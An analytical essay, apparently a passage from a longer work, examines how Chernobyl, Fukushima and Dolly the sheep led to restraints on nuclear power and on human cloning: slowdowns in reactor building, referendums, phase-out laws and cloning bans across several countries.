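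### Fewer new reactors without a ban

In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to measure the slowdown elsewhere. They treated the accident as a natural experiment, an unplanned event whose timing was unrelated to other countries' energy policies. If the growth of nuclear power changed abruptly then, the accident is a plausible cause.

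One study compared the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant. After the accident, the average country added between 0.3 and 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on whether the estimate was adjusted for national income or for each country's long-run trend. In the fifteen countries that were democracies in 1985, the fall was between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors a year. In the other nineteen, the study found a fall of about 0.3 with either adjustment and no fall without adjustment.

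*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier summary of the same research, attributes the fall to longer construction delays in democracies. Regulators there can change their requirements while a plant is half built, and opponents can keep protesting until it opens. Companies around the world have abandoned 90 reactors during construction since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States. The slowdown also had a perverse effect on safety, because utilities that could not open new reactors kept old ones running. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to those elsewhere.

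The contrast between democracies and other countries is smaller relative to the number of reactors they already had. In 1985, democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, an average of about twenty per country, while the others averaged fewer than four. Relative to those numbers, the other countries slowed down at least as much as democracies once the estimates account for income or trends.

A more serious problem is that the study counts reactors when they start operating. A reactor that opened in 1987 had usually been ordered many years earlier, often in the 1970s. If utilities stopped ordering in 1977, openings would drop at about the time of Chernobyl even without the accident. The study also has no unaffected countries for comparison, because they all heard the news. Makarin and colleagues calculate that the accident prevented 389 reactors by multiplying a fall of 0.3 reactors a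 year per country by 34 countries and 38 years. That is more reactors than the world had in 1985, and it assumes that the boom would have continued for decades.

Utilities' cancellations of reactors purely because of cost do not count as restraint, but delays might if opponents of nuclear power caused them on purpose.

### Who used the accident against nuclear power

Makarin and colleagues suspect that the fossil-fuel industry, which had lobbied against nuclear power since the 1950s, contributed to the slowdown after Chernobyl. They matched campaign donations from coal, oil and gas firms to votes in the United States Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to support nuclear power. Afterwards, a given member was less likely to vote for it when they received more of this money. The shift was concentrated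 in close votes, where 40 to 60 per cent of members voted yes.

The industry's political donations also rose in the 1986 election cycle, by about 40 per cent relative to those of other firms, although this estimate is statistically weak. The increase came from more firms giving, since those that gave did not clearly give larger sums. But oil companies had another reason to seek allies in Congress that year, because oil prices had collapsed after Saudi Arabia raised its output in 1985. A comparison with firms outside the energy business cannot separate the effect of the accident from that of the fall in oil prices. The change in how members voted is harder to explain by the oil price, though it remains a correlation.

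The pattern in Britain was similar. Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal miners, whose union had lost a long strike in 1985. After Chernobyl, MPs sponsored by miners' unions made more speeches against nuclear power than other MPs did, a difference that appeared in 1987 as a general election approached. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the miners' MPs did not start talking more about health or clean air in general.

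In both the United States and Britain, people who opposed nuclear power on economic grounds gained a safety argument that the public would listen to, much as the Australian Treasury did with Antarctic mining in 1989. But neither legislature banned new reactors. The American evidence comes from votes on regulation, research and money, while the British evidence comes only from speeches, because Parliament hardly ever voted on nuclear questions.

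### Fallout and the Green vote in Sweden

In Sweden, fallout depended mainly on where it happened to rain in the days after the accident. Some municipalities were heavily contaminated while others received almost none, which gives researchers comparison groups that the international data lack.

Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, used this variation to study votes for the Green Party, which formed in 1981 and opposed nuclear power from the start. The party won 1.7 per cent of the national vote in 1982 and 1.5 per cent in 1985, below the 4 per cent needed for seats in parliament. In 1988, at the first election after Chernobyl, it won 5.5 per cent and entered parliament.

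Mehic matched the election results to aerial measurements of radioactive caesium that the authorities made in May and June 1986. He expressed both in standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. Fallout one standard deviation higher was associated with a Green vote 0.19 standard deviations higher in 1988, relative to 1985. In municipalities above 37 kilobecquerels per square metre, a common threshold for contaminated land, the Green vote was about one standard deviation higher. Fallout did not predict changes in the Green vote between 1982 and 1985, before the accident, which is consistent with Chernobyl having caused the later difference.

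The new Green voters came mostly from the governing Social Democrats, and turnout did not change. Surveys also showed less support for nuclear power where more caesium had fallen. People in those places worried more than other Swedes about cancer, polluted air and water, and harm to future generations, but they were no more afraid of a major accident in Sweden. The effect on voting fell to about 0.13 standard deviations in 1991 and 1994 and then disappeared.

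This is good evidence that direct exposure to a disaster changes votes, though the effect was modest outside the worst-hit places. It does not show how much Chernobyl contributed to the Greens' national rise, because Mehic compared municipalities with each other and people in all of them had seen the news. Political scientists think the Greens also benefited from the deaths of thousands of seals off the Swedish coast in 1988, which many people blamed on pollution, although a virus turned out to be responsible.

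The Greens' success did not quickly change nuclear policy. Mehic saw no major sign that the established parties were reconsidering it, and the Social Democrats had close ties to unions in steel and paper, industries that needed a lot of electricity. Sweden had already held a referendum on phasing out nuclear power in 1980, after Three Mile Island. Mehic instead links the Greens to a carbon tax, which the government decided on in 1990.

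Green parties also entered the parliaments of Austria in 1986 and the Netherlands in 1989. By 1998 they belonged to governing coalitions in Finland, France and Germany, and Germany decided on a nuclear phase-out in 2000. Chernobyl may have contributed to that decision by strengthening the Greens, who wanted it, but the West German Greens had already won seats in 1983, three years before the accident.

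### Whether construction was already falling

To avoid counting old orders, Csereklyei measured how much reactor capacity began construction each year in 31 countries between 1965 and 2009. She controlled for energy consumption and for the previous year's construction starts, since countries that are already building tend to continue. She found that Three Mile Island had no measurable effect on construction starts worldwide, but Chernobyl had a strong negative effect.

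The size of the effect is uncertain. Csereklyei concludes that builders would have started 82 per cent more capacity a year without Chernobyl, but her estimate of −0.82 is on a logarithmic scale, where it corresponds to a fall of about 56 per cent. Any percentage is unreliable, because in at least half of her observations a country started nothing, and she had to add a megawatt to every figure to take logarithms. She also tried 30,504 combinations of durations for the effects of three accidents in each country and kept the combination that fitted best, which makes it easier to find lasting effects. For China and Russia, this procedure found a lasting effect from a small Swiss accident in 1969, which she herself considers unlikely.

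Csereklyei's data also support the rival explanation that nuclear construction was already declining. Construction starts had fallen significantly by 1977. Demand for large power stations that run continuously had grown by 6 to 7 per cent a year in the 1960s but weakened after the oil crisis of 1973–74. High inflation and interest rates then hurt nuclear power in particular, because a utility has to pay for a reactor years before it can sell any electricity. By 1979 the industry already had too much capacity. When Csereklyei added a steady downward trend to her model, the estimated effect of Chernobyl shrank by about a third but remained statistically significant. She found no significant effect of interest rates or inflation, but she had complete figures for only two countries.

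Another explanation is that the industry ran out of suitable new customers. In *Failing the formative phase*, Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021) studied when 79 countries connected their first sizeable commercial reactor to the grid between 1950 and 2018. They largely explained the timing by the size of a country's economy, its growth in electricity demand, its energy imports and its closeness to a major supplier of the technology. According to *Why is nuclear power not used in more countries?*, a summary from Lund University's environmental economics institute (IIIEE), every rich or large country with fast-growing demand had adopted nuclear power by the end of the 1980s, except those with very large fossil fuel reserves, and no such markets were left by the 1990s.

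This can explain why hardly any new countries adopted nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not why countries that already had reactors stopped building more, and those countries had provided most of the growth. They may already have had enough capacity. France, for example, had more than it needed by the mid-1980s and at times had to run its reactors below full power.

The effects of cost and public opposition are also hard to separate. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links stronger environmental politics in American states to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. If local opposition raised costs, as this suggests, the cost-driven decline in nuclear construction before 1986 was partly political.

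The studies disagree most about the United States. Makarin and colleagues project the earlier growth forward and calculate that Chernobyl prevented 173 reactors there. Csereklyei finds that it had practically no effect, because American utilities had almost no new projects left. The evidence fits Csereklyei's account better. After Three Mile Island, utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders and began no construction for about thirty years. The American reactors that opened in the mid-1980s came from older orders.

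Chernobyl probably deepened a worldwide decline in nuclear construction that had started about ten years earlier and made a recovery less likely. Global nuclear capacity continued to rise, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026).

### Which countries changed course

Csereklyei found no relationship between how long nuclear construction stayed depressed in a country and how far its capital was from the Chernobyl reactor. The Kennan Institute, an American centre for research on Russia and Ukraine, even observes that countries nearer the site seem less affected by the memory of the disaster.

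In Poland, campaigners used Chernobyl to oppose the nuclear station planned at Żarnowiec, on the Baltic coast. They held hunger strikes, occupied rooftops and organised marches by mothers with prams. Nearly a million people took part in a regional referendum in 1990, and the campaign succeeded in stopping the station, according to *The Political Afterlife of a Nuclear Catastrophe* in the London Ukrainian Review. The end of communist rule helped, because a government newly answerable to voters could not easily ignore them.

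The Soviet nuclear industry likewise stopped expanding only in the late 1980s, when political liberalisation gave the public a way to object. In Ukraine, huge protests in 1989 combined fear of reactors with hostility to Soviet rule. But after independence the country badly needed energy, and the movement faded, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. By 2016, reactors supplied more than half of Ukraine's electricity.

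Finland is harder to classify. The share of Finns with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 per cent after Chernobyl, and Csereklyei lists the country among those that halted construction. But her statistical model dates the Finnish decline to Three Mile Island. Construction resumed in 2005.

She also finds no significant effect in Italy, even though Italy made the clearest decision of all. This is because she counted construction starts but not closures, and Italy was starting few reactors anyway. Construction statistics may therefore not show a ban, just as they can show a slowdown that nobody decided on.

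| Country | Situation before the accident | What followed | Chernobyl's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Three working stations, another under construction | Referendums in 1987, all stations closed by 1990 | Probably founding |
| Poland | First station planned | Regional referendum and end of the project in 1990 | Probably founding, with the change of regime |
| Ukraine | Reactors running and the Soviet industry growing | Mass protests, then renewed reliance on reactors | A pause, but no lasting restraint |
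| Finland | Reactors running | No new construction until 2005 | Possibly hardening |
| Belgium and West Germany | Large nuclear programmes | Long halt in new construction, phase-out decisions only in 2003 and 2000 | Possibly hardening, no ban at the time |
| Sweden | Referendum on a phase-out already held | More Green votes, no major change by the established parties | Little direct effect on policy |
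| United States | New construction had already stopped | More opposition in Congress, no federal ban | At most hardening |
| France | More capacity than it needed | Fewer construction starts | Probably small |
| Japan | Building reactors | Construction continued | None visible |

Austria and Denmark do not belong in the table because they had turned away from nuclear power before 1986.

Italy and Poland are the two cases where Chernobyl most probably founded a restraint. Besides a fear of radiation, both countries had a chance to vote soon after the accident, and both could give up nuclear power fairly easily because Italy had only a few working stations and Poland had none. Belgium and Sweden each depended on reactors for about half of their electricity and kept them running. They could stop building new reactors much more easily than they could close the ones they had.

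## How Fukushima restored nuclear phase-outs that governments had relaxed

By 2010, Germany and Italy were retreating from earlier decisions to give up nuclear power. Germany, which had decided in 2000 to close its reactors, let them run longer. Italy, which had closed its own after the referendums of 1987, planned to build new ones. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Reactors overheated, radiation escaped and tens of thousands of people had to leave their homes. Within four months, Germany had resumed its phase-out and Italian voters had stopped the new reactors.

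Neither country needed a new idea. Each had recently had a restraint in law, and opponents of nuclear power wanted it back.

### Germany's return to its old timetable

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had turned the German phase-out into law on 22 April 2002. The law was based on an average reactor life of 32 years, which implied that the last reactor would close in about 2021. Each reactor received an allowance of electricity that it could still produce, so its closing date depended on how quickly it used that allowance.

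In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU) and Free Democrats (FDP) raised the allowances, which postponed the phase-out without abolishing it. In *Agency and Leadership in the Post-Fukushima Nuclear Energy Discourse in Germany*, Haunss and Nullmeier treat the extension and its reversal soon afterwards as two unusually sharp changes of policy.

The reversal began within days of the Fukushima accident, when the German government took the country's seven oldest reactors off the grid under a moratorium. An eighth, Krümmel, had been out of service since an accident in 2009 and stayed closed, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Germany votes to dump nuclear power*.

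Baden-Württemberg, where two of the seven reactors were located, held a state election sixteen days after the earthquake. The CDU had governed the state for 58 years. The Greens won 24.2 per cent of the vote, 12.5 points more than in 2006, according to the official returns in Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Wahl zum 15. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg* (2011). The CDU fell by 5.2 points to 39.0 per cent and the FDP by 5.4 points to 5.3 per cent. Turnout rose from 53.4 to 66.3 per cent. The CDU remained the largest party, but the statistical office reported that it and the FDP together held only 67 of the 138 seats, which left the Greens and Social Democrats with a majority.

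The defeat could not have caused the moratorium, which came first, although ministers knew that the election was coming. It probably did more to make the moratorium permanent, because it showed Merkel's coalition that a temporary shutdown had not been enough to save it in one of its safest states. The election returns do not record voters' reasons, so it is harder to say how many of the new Green votes came from the accident.

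An ethics commission then recommended applying the original phase-out to the nine reactors still in operation, and the government agreed on 30 May. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the law on 30 June by 513 votes to 79, with eight abstentions. According to Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, the Left was the only party to vote against it, because it wanted a faster exit. The law passed the upper house on 8 July (*German parliament backs nuclear exit by 2022*, 2011) and came into force on 6 August. Eight reactors lost their licences immediately, and the other nine received final closing dates, the last of them 31 December 2022.

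The new end date was close to the one implied by the 2002 law, so Fukushima roughly restored the timetable that Germany had relaxed a few months earlier. But the 2011 law was stricter. It closed eight reactors immediately, cutting nuclear power's share of German electricity from about 22 to 16 per cent, and set dates by which each remaining reactor had to close even if it had not used up its allowance. The law also had much wider support, because the parties that had passed the extension now voted to repeal it.

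Uekoetter (2012) calls Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima "the final step in a long farewell" and thinks that the accident's importance, even in Germany, is more complicated than it seems. The history supports him, since campaigners had been protesting for three decades and the phase-out was already law. But that history doesn't explain why the government repealed an extension of the reactors' lives that it had just passed. Without the accident, the extension would probably have stood at least until the 2013 federal election. If the Social Democrats and Greens had won then, they might have restored the old timetable.

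The operators challenged the law in court. The Federal Constitutional Court found most of it constitutional but held that parts violated the right to property (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). According to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, by the federal nuclear safety office BASE, the Bundestag let the last three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, run a little past their final date after Russia's invasion of Ukraine reopened the debate on energy supply. They shut on 15 April 2023.

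### Italy's second vote against nuclear power

Silvio Berlusconi's government hoped that new reactors would supply a quarter of Italy's electricity by 2030, according to NS Energy's *Italy votes against nuclear power plans* (2011). In 2010 the country got about 65 per cent of its electricity from fossil fuels and imported another 13 per cent.

Italian opponents of nuclear power were already seeking a referendum before the accident. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reported that Antonio Di Pietro, leader of the Italy of Values party, had launched a petition drive in 2010. Ballotpedia's *Italian Referendum on Nuclear Power Growth, 2011* dates the petition's submission to January 2011.

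Fukushima may have affected turnout in Italy's national referendum on nuclear power. A referendum to repeal an Italian law is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes, and according to WISE, none had reached that level since 1995. *Italians reject resumption of nuclear plants in referendum* (Kyodo News, 2011) reported that polls after Fukushima found 70 per cent of Italians opposed to resuming nuclear power, and that in May about 97 per cent of voters in a regional referendum in Sardinia rejected new plants. *Italy votes no to nuclear power* (Physics Today, 2011) reported that Berlusconi tried several ways to stop the national vote, but the country's highest appeal court ruled that it should go ahead.

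Italians voted on 12 and 13 June. Turnout on the nuclear question was 54.79 per cent, and 94.05 per cent of voters rejected new reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy says no* (2011). Some press reports gave 57 per cent, a provisional turnout figure that excluded Italians abroad. Before the polls closed, Berlusconi conceded that Italy would have to "say goodbye to nuclear power".

The figure of 94 per cent overstates how united Italians were, because supporters of nuclear power could help their side more by staying at home than by voting. Even so, 25.6 million people, about half of the electorate, voted against new reactors. It is less clear that they all turned out because of Fukushima, since they were also voting on water privatisation, water tariffs and a law that shielded government ministers from prosecution. DW's *Key votes* (2011), a report by the German broadcaster, described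 the nuclear question as by far the most important. The accident probably brought enough people to the polls to make the vote valid, but the other questions could have done so without it.

### Switzerland's slower route to a ban

Switzerland had no phase-out to restore, and its ten-year moratorium on new plants, which voters had approved in 1990, had expired. In 2008 three companies applied to build new plants. In February 2011, 51.2 per cent of voters in the canton of Bern backed replacing their existing plant (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016, *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*). The Fukushima accident happened the next month, and the government soon decided to close the country's reactors gradually, with a planned end in 2034.

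Turning that decision into law took six years. Parliament approved a new energy strategy in 2016, but the right-wing Swiss People's Party forced a national vote on it, according to European Sources Online's *Swiss give green light for renewables and nuclear phase out*. Some businesses and environmental groups also opposed the strategy. On 21 May 2017, 58.2 per cent of voters approved the law.

World Nuclear News' *Swiss voters approve gradual nuclear phase out* explains that the law forbids licences for new reactors and "basic changes" to existing plants, but lets the five existing reactors run for as long as the safety inspectorate considers them safe. The previous November, the Swiss had rejected a phase-out proposal that would have forced working reactors to close. The two votes are easier to reconcile than JURIST's *Switzerland voters back renewable energy plan* (2017) suggests when it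 describes the second as overturning the first, because the law voters approved does not force working reactors to close.

Fukushima probably founded this ban, since a month before the accident applicants were still seeking to build new plants and a narrow majority in Bern supported construction. But fear alone can't explain a vote held six years later. By then energy prices were very low, according to the Swiss government's *Energy Act (EnA)*, so giving up new plants was a smaller sacrifice than it had seemed in 2008. The restraint had also weakened by the time it passed parliament and the referendum, because the final law set no closing date.

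### Countries that kept nuclear power

In Britain the accident led to little debate and essentially no change in energy policy, according to *Climate policies after Fukushima*, which compares Britain with Germany and Japan. China, which was building reactors at the time, continued to expand its nuclear industry.

France is a more useful comparison because nuclear power was a prominent issue in its presidential election in spring 2012. Support for nuclear power fell immediately after the accident, then recovered over five surveys reported in *A Campaign Effect* (Brouard, Gougou and colleagues, 2013). The share of people in favour of producing nuclear energy rose from 50 per cent in October 2011 to 58 per cent in December, 61 per cent in February and March, and 66 per cent in May 2012. Brouard and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy media coverage, a new party-political divide over the issue,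 and the way President Nicolas Sarkozy and other supporters of nuclear power reframed it during the campaign. Those supporters were defending a large industry of 58 reactors, which produced about 80 per cent of France's electricity in the 2000s.

French opinion was less firmly pro-nuclear than these figures suggest. In two surveys in late 2011, 56 per cent of respondents preferred to abandon nuclear power gradually and not replace old plants. Many people evidently supported the existing reactors but did not want new ones, which is close to what the Swiss later voted for.

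Japan shut down its entire nuclear fleet after the accident, but it adopted no permanent ban, and no law required the reactors to stay closed. In September 2012, after a national debate on energy, the Democratic Party of Japan's cabinet decided to phase out nuclear power by 2039. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* links the plan's quick reversal to a failure to turn the debate into electoral power, and adds that flaws in the official consultation gave supporters of nuclear power grounds to challenge the outcome. Shinzo Abe, whose party won the general election that December, declared that a phase-out would be irresponsible for a country with few resources, according to Takao.

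### How far opinion moved, and for how long

The polling network WIN-Gallup International ran the widest survey from 21 March to 10 April 2011, starting ten days after the accident. It asked people in 47 countries for their current view of nuclear energy and the view they had held before the earthquake. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 of these countries, excluding Japan. Support fell from 51 per cent, as respondents recalled their earlier views, to 46.5 per cent after the accident.

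Even this modest fall may be exaggerated. The pollsters reminded people of the accident before asking them to recall their earlier opinion, which could have made them more aware of having changed their minds. Latré and colleagues could not check this for most countries because they had no comparable surveys from before the accident.

National differences in opinion do not match the differences in policy. Support fell by 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea, roughly three times the average, yet both countries kept their nuclear programmes. Latré and colleagues found larger falls in countries closer to Japan, but not when they excluded its near neighbours. Neither press freedom nor a country's dependence on nuclear power made a significant difference. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, which used polls taken between 1996 and 2016 instead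 of people's recollections, found that dependence on nuclear power did matter, but little else about a country helped explain the shifts.

In some places opinion recovered quickly or barely moved. UKERC's *Survey into public perceptions of nuclear energy* summarises a comparison of British and Japanese surveys from 2005 to 2011. The comparison found no significant change in Britain, where about a third of people viewed nuclear power favourably, but a significant fall in trust in nuclear safety and regulation in Japan. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports that attitudes in its study area had partly recovered three years after the accident, though people were more opposed than before to a plant in their own city.

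Swiss opinion stayed negative for longer. In an annual survey of about 700 people, worry about radioactive contamination rose from 5.1 to 5.7 on a ten-point scale between 2010 and 2011. Kristiansen and colleagues then surveyed 657 people in 2012, 1,013 in 2013 and 1,000 in 2014. On a scale from 1 (in favour of nuclear energy) to 4 (against), the average was 2.9 in 2012 and 2013 and 2.8 in 2014, a small recovery. These surveys began a year after the accident, so they do not measure how much opinion changed at first.

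### Whether a ready law, a movement and a vote explain the difference

Preparation might explain which countries acted, if the size of the shift in opinion does not. *Crisis, Policy Discourse, and Major Policy Change* (2015) compares political debate in Germany and Japan and concludes that a crisis can bring a major policy change when a minority coalition already has alternative proposals. Where the people who run a policy field are united, they face less pressure and make only small adjustments.

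In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2017) studied twelve democracies over the two years after the accident. They suggest, as hypotheses for further research, that policy is more likely to change when intense protest has the support of both public opinion and major political allies, and that such protest is more likely where campaigners can draw on existing organisations and an existing debate.

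The cases can be compared on two of the conditions, a restraint to return to and a vote soon after the accident:

| Country | Restraint to return to | Next major vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Phase-out timetable of 2002 | State election, March 2011 | Phase-out restored and hardened |
| Italy | No nuclear power since 1990 | Referendum, June 2011 | Return to nuclear power stopped |
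| Switzerland | Expired moratorium on new plants | Federal election, October 2011 | Ban on new plants approved in 2017 |
| France | None | Presidential election, spring 2012 | Reactors kept |
| Japan | None | General election, December 2012 | Temporary shutdown, phase-out plan dropped |
| Britain | None | General election, 2015 | No real change |

Germany and Italy fit the explanation best. Both had organised opponents of nuclear power, a vote within about three months of the accident, and a restraint they could restore by undoing a recent decision. Switzerland had to write a new law, which took much longer and produced a weaker restraint.

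An election alone was not enough to secure a phase-out. In France the campaign helped supporters of nuclear power, and in Japan an election brought in a government that rejected the phase-out. Opponents of nuclear power were better placed to benefit from an election where they had a specific measure to demand and strong parties to back it.

The comparison is limited because it covers only a few countries and because it is easy to pick out the conditions that mattered once the outcomes are known. The countries also differed in how much they depended on nuclear power. Italy had no working reactors, while nuclear power supplied less than a quarter of Germany's electricity and most of France's. That difference could explain much of the contrast between the three even if none of them had held a vote.

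Sweden did not restore its earlier nuclear restraint after Fukushima, although it had a Green Party in parliament. In 2010 parliament had narrowly voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones, reversing a policy that dated from the 1980 referendum. Sweden had held a general election six months before the accident, and the next was not due until 2014.

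## How Dolly the sheep spurred bans on human cloning without any accident

Unlike the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, the birth of Dolly the sheep hurt nobody. Yet within a year of its announcement in February 1997, the American president had barred federal money for human cloning, UNESCO had condemned the practice, and nineteen European states had signed a treaty against it. Dolly's birth was a capability demonstration, an event that shows a feared technology is possible but does not cause the feared harm.

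### How the Roslin team made Dolly

Nearly every cell in an animal's body carries a full set of genes, but a specialised cell, such as one from the skin or udder, uses only some of them. Most biologists doubted that a specialised cell from an adult could be used to produce a new animal. In earlier experiments, nuclei from adult frog cells had produced tadpoles but no adult frogs.

*Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) describes how a team at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh and the company PPL Therapeutics cloned Dolly. The method, somatic cell nuclear transfer, puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. The team grew udder cells from a six-year-old ewe in a dish, then cut their serum to a twentieth of the earlier level for five days, which made them stop dividing. They removed the genetic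 material from another ewe's egg, then used electrical pulses to fuse the egg with an udder cell and start it developing. Most of the embryos spent six days in a sheep's tied-off oviduct before the team transferred the survivors to surrogate mothers.

Few attempts succeeded. Of 277 fused eggs, 29 grew into embryos suitable for transfer. Thirteen ewes received them, one became pregnant, and Dolly was born on 5 July 1996. The team also cloned lambs from fetal and embryonic cells. Across those pregnancies and Dolly's, 62 per cent of the fetuses detected by ultrasound died before birth, compared with an estimated 6 per cent after natural mating.

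Dolly was cloned from an adult cell, while earlier cloned sheep came from embryonic cells. The University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly* identifies the first cloned mammal as a sheep born in Cambridge in 1984, and the Roslin team cloned two more sheep, Megan and Morag, in 1995. Nobody knows what an embryo will grow into, but using an adult cell made it possible to copy an animal that people already knew, and perhaps a person. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the American president, called such a copy a "delayed" genetic twin and thought this prospect explained the public's overwhelming concern.

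The Roslin paper discussed livestock breeding and did not mention human cloning. Other researchers told Scientific American that the method might not work in other species (*A Clone in Sheep's Clothing*). But news of Dolly, which broke over the weekend of 22 February 1997, made human cloning seem near, and the institute received 3,000 phone calls in a week.

### The orders, treaties and declarations that followed

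President Bill Clinton responded on the Monday with his *Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro* (1997), in which he asked for a review of the legal and ethical issues within ninety days. That week Senator Christopher Bond introduced a bill to permanently ban federal funding of human cloning, according to BioCentury's *Drawing the line at humans* (1997). On 4 March Clinton ordered federal agencies not to fund human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off.

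The order stopped no existing work. The Minnesota Daily's *Clinton bars federal research human cloning* reported that Clinton acknowledged the government was not funding any such research and said he wanted to keep it that way. He acted after learning that scientists in Oregon had cloned two monkeys from embryos. Harold Varmus, the head of the National Institutes of Health, told the Los Angeles Times that the president was trying to reassure the public and give the commission time to think (*Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*).

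The commission delivered its report, *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), on 9 June. Its members disagreed about whether cloning a child was wrong in itself, but they agreed that the technique was not yet safe to try. The commission therefore asked Congress, in *Recommendations of the Commission*, to ban any attempt to create a child by cloning, whether publicly or privately funded. Under its proposal, the law would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, and would not restrict animal cloning or the copying of human genes and cells.

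International bodies acted over the following months. UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome on 11 November 1997. Article 11 describes reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a child) as contrary to human dignity and a practice states should not permit. On 12 January 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead.

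The United Nations took longer and achieved less. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and many other countries wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research as well, but Britain and others refused to give up that research. The treaty talks failed, and on 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that considers research cloning compatible with both can read this wording as allowing it.

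| Measure | Date | What it forbids or condemns | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential order | 4 March 1997 | Federal spending on human cloning | Federal agencies |
| UNESCO declaration | 11 November 1997 | Reproductive cloning | Nobody |
| Council of Europe protocol | Signed from January 1998, in force March 2001 | Creating a genetically identical human being | States that ratify it |
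| British Human Reproductive Cloning Act | 4 December 2001 | Placing a cloned embryo in a woman | Everyone in the United Kingdom |
| UN declaration | 8 March 2005 | All human cloning, with the qualification above | Nobody |

The protocol is the only binding international measure of the five, but it does not bind Britain or Germany. Only parties to the Council's wider convention on biomedicine, the Oviedo Convention, can ratify it, and neither country has joined.

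### Why the United States has no federal ban

On the day he received the commission's report, Clinton sent Congress a bill that followed its advice. A draft in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council set the law to expire after five years and expressly protected the use of nuclear transfer to clone cells and tissues.

That protection divided people who all opposed cloned babies. Baptist Press, a news service of the Southern Baptist churches, warned that private clinics could keep cloning human embryos as long as they did not implant them. The campaign group RAFI, now called ETC Group, complained that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety. Scientists and patients' groups hoped that cloned embryos would supply cells for treating disease.

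A broader Republican bill failed in the Senate in February 1998, and the dispute outlasted Clinton's presidency. The House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning, including for research, in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. Supporters of research offered a ban on reproductive cloning alone. Opponents of abortion rejected it because a law that let scientists create cloned embryos but not implant them would in effect require the embryos' destruction. Each side preferred no law to the other side's law, so Congress never banned reproductive cloning, even though almost everybody opposed it.

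Other rules partly fill the gap. California passed the first state ban in 1997, and the Food and Drug Administration has claimed since 1998 that any attempt to clone a person requires its permission.

### Where Dolly founded a ban and where it hardened one

On 21 February 1997, the day before the news of Dolly broke, laws on human cloning differed widely between countries. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 already made it a crime to produce a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, fetus or person, living or dead. Dolly therefore could not have founded Germany's restraint, although lawyers later argued over whether the Act's wording covered the method used to create her.

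Britain's restraint dated from the same year but had a less obvious weakness. The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* forbade anyone to create an embryo without a licence, and no licence could authorise replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell. The Roslin team had instead replaced the nucleus of an egg, which this ban did not cover. The Act also defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but cloning involves no fertilisation. The Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* says the gap arose because people did not think the technique possible in 1990. An opposing commentary from the same charity, *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, argues that an official report had discussed nuclear replacement in 1984 and that Parliament had clearly meant to ban cloning.

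The Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion group, took the question to court. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the 1990 Act did not govern cloned embryos, so the licensing authority could no longer block reproductive cloning by refusing a licence. According to the Department of Health's notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), the government introduced a bill on 21 November, the Commons completed all its stages on the 29th, and it became law on 4 December, nineteen days after the ruling. Anyone who placed in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation now faced up to ten years in prison.

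The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 18 January 2002, as a health minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2002), and the House of Lords agreed with the appeal judges in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). Britain would therefore have kept its ban without the new Act. Dolly strengthened British restraint by exposing a legal gap that led to a separate criminal offence. The government had promised such a law before the ruling, but the court case determined when it was passed.

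American limits on federal money also came before Dolly. Lisa Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that in 1994 the Clinton administration had barred the National Institutes of Health from funding the creation of embryos for research, and that Congress had extended the restriction. The restriction did not clearly cover embryos meant for implantation, or every federal agency. Clinton's order closed those loopholes, so it is another case of hardening an existing restriction.

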